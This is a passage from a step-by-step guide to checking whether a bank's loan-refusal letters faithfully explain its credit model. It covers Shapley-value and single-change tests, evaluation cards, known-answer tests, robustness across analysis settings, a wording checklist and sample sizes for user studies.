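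Without a stated purpose, the bank would have too many properties to test. Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, according to Stumpf, Teso and Daly's summary of his talk in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany.

The bank must also find out whether the model or a loan officer made the decision. If an application passes the model but an officer then refuses it, the CFPB's interpretation requires the reasons to come from the officer's assessment, so even a faithful explanation of the model would not provide them.

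To check this step, the bank can ask a lending manager and a developer separately what result would show that the letter is false. The step fails if one would check the model and the other would check whether the applicant later repaid a loan elsewhere. The bank should then rewrite its description of what is being explained before it tests anything.

### Step 2: choose a faithfulness test and justify it

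Shanklin and colleagues examined a method proposed by Nair and other researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors, so several measures of credit history might become one reason. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

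Shanklin and colleagues rewrote this procedure in terms of their faithfulness functional to identify the choices built into it. Two matter most here, the first being the choice of reference applicant. A notice has to explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving her, so they favour a reference close to the approval line. The CFPB's interpretation supports this, since one of its two example methods compares an applicant with people at or just above the passing score. Nair's method permits such a reference, but the published illustration uses someone with a favourable value on every feature.

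The second choice is how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would have removed the full 4. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

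Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking assigns no effect to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports using a reference near the approval line but does not determine how to treat joint effects.

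In the invented loan data, low income and high debt have a large joint effect, so the letter's purpose determines which facts it must name:

| Purpose of the letter | Test | What the letter must name |
|---|---|---|
| Show what counted most against her, compared with the reference applicant | Shapley values | The default |
| Show which single change would have reversed the refusal | Replace one fact at a time | Her income |
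| Do both | Both tests | The default and her income |

A reference near the approval line also has a drawback in this case. The approved applicants closest to the line score 0.6, and they have all defaulted. If the bank compares her with someone who has a default but a good income and little debt, the gap is 0.4, with 0.25 attributed to income, 0.15 to debt and none to the default. This correctly describes what separated her from people who only just got a loan, but it would not alert her if the default on her record belonged to someone else.

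One workable rule is to list up to four facts, starting with any whose replacement alone would have reversed the refusal, then adding others in order of Shapley value, measured against an applicant with a clean record. For the refused applicant, this gives income, default and debt. The bank's lawyers would have to confirm that the rule is acceptable. The CFPB allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but both examples assume a separate score for each factor, which a model with joint effects does not have.

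The letter could then read: "We refused your application because of your income, a past default and your existing debt. We would have approved it if your income had been $60,000, with no other changes. Removing the default alone would not have been enough."

The bank should record why it chose each test. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an "evaluation card" for this, based on the model cards that developers publish with AI models. They designed it for papers that introduce new measures, after finding in eleven surveys that such papers often do not say what a measure is for or when it is valid. A bank can fill in the main fields for its own test:

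| Field | Entry for replacing one fact at a time |
|---|---|
| Target property | Faithfulness of the letter's claims about single changes |
| Grounding level | Functionally grounded, with no people involved |
| Context | One applicant, one version of the model |
| Assumptions | The altered application describes someone who could exist |
| Validation evidence | Results on models with known answers (step 3) |
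| Gaming risk | Choosing a reference income so high that it would reverse almost any refusal |
| Known failure cases | Two facts that are each enough for the same penalty |
| Handling of disagreement | This test decides the claims about changes, and Shapley values order the remaining reasons |

A completed card gives an auditor something specific to dispute, though it does not show that the test is right. This step fails if the bank cannot justify a choice by the letter's purpose, or if it made the choice after seeing which letters would result. In either case, the bank should treat the choice as open and try the alternatives in step 4.

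### Step 3: test it on cases with a known answer

The bank next writes a few small models by hand, so that it knows how each one decides. One should apply a penalty only when two facts occur together, and another should apply it when either fact is present. A third should ignore postcodes in data where postcodes correlate with defaults. The bank then generates letters for invented applicants and compares the letters with the models' formulas.

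The procedure fails if a letter cites the postcode, omits a fact that would have reversed the refusal if it alone had been different, or promises approval after a change that would not have led to approval. The bank must then correct the procedure, not just the faulty letters. If it finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, it can be 95% confident that the error rate for cases of that kind is below about 1%. The real model may produce other kinds of cases, so the error rate in use may differ.

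The claims about changes need no such estimate, because the bank can check each one before sending the letter. It enters an income of $60,000, leaves everything else the same and runs the model. It then restores her real income, removes the default and runs the model again. If either result contradicts the letter, the bank does not send it.

The bank should also test incomes above $60,000, because applicants will assume that earning more cannot hurt. If the model approves her at $60,000 but refuses her at $65,000, the sentence is true but misleading. The bank could look for a higher income above which the model keeps approving her, but a model that penalises extra income probably has a fault that rewording the explanation cannot fix.

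Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking technical soundness before running user studies. This makes sense for the main study, since the bank would gain little by learning that people understand a false letter. But the bank can show a draft to a few applicants much earlier to find out whether it answers their questions.

### Step 4: repeat the analysis with other defensible settings

For a larger model with, say, a hundred features, the bank would have to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders, and it could reasonably group the features in more than one way. Another analyst might make different choices and get different reasons.

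Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is stable enough to file with a regulator. It was designed for circuits, but works for refusal letters too:

1. List the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each.
2. Fix in code how a result becomes a written claim, without using a language model.
3. Run every combination and find the most common claim.
4. Accept the claim only if its share of the results, $\pi^*$, is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the reader will tolerate.
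5. Report how often pairs of settings disagree and how many settings gave no result, and check whether averages hide differences between groups.

Suppose the bank tries five reference applicants, two ways of grouping features and three random samples, which makes 30 combinations. If 27 of them produce the same reasons, $\pi^*$ is 0.9. The letter passes if the bank tolerates 10% disagreement but fails if it tolerates only 5%. Mahale used limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the GPT-2 circuits, with a share of 41%, failed all three.

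The rule measures agreement, so settings that share a flaw can all pass. A bank could also pass by listing only settings it knows will agree, or by making a claim so vague, such as "your credit profile", that every setting supports it. The bank should therefore fix the list of settings and the form of the reasons before it sees any results, and an outsider should review both.

The list should include only choices that the purpose does not determine. Shapley values and single replacements measure different things about the loan, so they can disagree even when both are stable.

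If the letter fails, the bank should find out which setting causes the disagreement. If the cause is random error, it can take more samples. If the cause is the choice of reference applicant, it can average over a group of similar people. It should not just drop the reasons on which the settings disagree, because the law forbids leaving out a principal reason. If there are four or fewer candidate reasons, it can name them all. If there are many and the bank has no defensible way to choose between them, it can't give accurate principal reasons and should use a simpler model for these decisions.

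### Step 5: check the wording against a list

Someone who did not write the letter now compares it with a short list of requirements:

- It gives no more than four reasons, and the model used all of them.
- Each reason is specific. "Income" passes but "internal policy" does not.
- It separates reasons for the refusal from general background.
- It describes each change as affecting this decision, without promising approval in future.
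- It tells the applicant how to correct a wrong entry in her file.

Only part of this list comes from the law. Stating the direction of each reason would also help. A bank may legally cite just "income" in a notice, but "income too low for your level of debt" gives the applicant more information. The fuller reason is also a stronger claim, so the bank must check it against the model.

A failure here can usually be fixed by rewriting the letter, but rewriting can change what the letter claims. If an editor shortens "with an income of $60,000" to "with a higher income", the sentence is easier to read but wrongly implies that any pay rise would be enough. Any changed claim therefore has to go back through step 3.

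### Step 6: run a study with applicants

The bank does not have to design the study from nothing. Groups at the Dagstuhl seminar drafted three designs for others to reuse:

| Purpose | Participants and task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Medical experts correct its labels for 20 tumour images, about three of them wrong | Accuracy of the experts with the model, and of the retrained model |
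| Checking fairness | Applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs judge a hiring system | Perceived fairness, and understanding of the explanations |
| Supporting decisions | Nurses choose which patient gets an intensive-care bed, before and after seeing a model's ranking | Correct choices and appropriate reliance |

These studies are still plans, and the hiring design relies heavily on questionnaires. The intensive-care design would suit the bank's loan officers because it records their first judgement and includes cases where the model is wrong. For applicants, the bank needs the design's optional test, in which people predict the model's output.

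The bank could recruit people online to play the role of applicants, as the hiring group suggests. It would randomly assign each person to one of three versions of the letter: a bare refusal, the old letter that cites default and debt, or the new one. Each person would read letters to five invented applicants and answer four questions about each applicant, such as whether the model would approve the applicant without the default. The bank would score the answers against the model's real decisions. Separate questions would test whether people recognise what the letter doesn't tell them, such as whether an extra $1,000 of income would have been enough.

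Baer and colleagues calculated for their heatmap study that 50 people per group could detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points with 80% power. This means that if the true difference were that large, about 80 of 100 such studies would find it. The number needed depends on how much people's scores vary. For a simple comparison of two averages at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

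$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores, both in percentage points. By this formula, 50 people are enough if $\sigma$ is about 15. If applicants' scores vary more, with a $\sigma$ of 25, the bank needs 133 per group. It should run a small pilot to estimate $\sigma$ before it decides.

The bank should choose its pass mark before the study. For example, it could require the new letter to raise accuracy by at least 10 points over the old one. If the results are compatible with both no improvement and a 10-point improvement, the study is inconclusive, and the bank needs a new, larger one.

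An average can also hide a serious misunderstanding. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing individual questions instead of total scores. The bank needs an overall score for its pass mark, but it should also check how many readers of the new letter think that clearing the default would have got the applicant the loan. If 5 of 50 people think so, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%, so a group of 50 is too small to show that this mistake is rare.

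Participants should also rate how well they understand each decision. Stumpf and colleagues advise comparing these ratings with people's actual understanding, to check whether their confidence is justified. If the new letter raises confidence but not accuracy, the bank should reject it, even if people prefer it.

The bank's next step should depend on how the letter fails. If people misread one sentence, the bank can rewrite it, check it again and test it on new participants. If they understand each sentence but cannot apply it to other cases, a page where they can change the figures and see the model's decision may help more than another letter. If people playing applicants do well but real applicants do not, the bank should interview some of the real ones, who may be anxious, have less time or want to know something else.

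A letter that passes still needs a trial in real use, because someone who understands a refusal may still be unable to correct her record or raise her income. The bank must also repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever it retrains the model, since claims that were true of the old version may no longer hold. It needs to repeat the study only if the wording changes or the new model produces kinds of reasons that participants have not seen.
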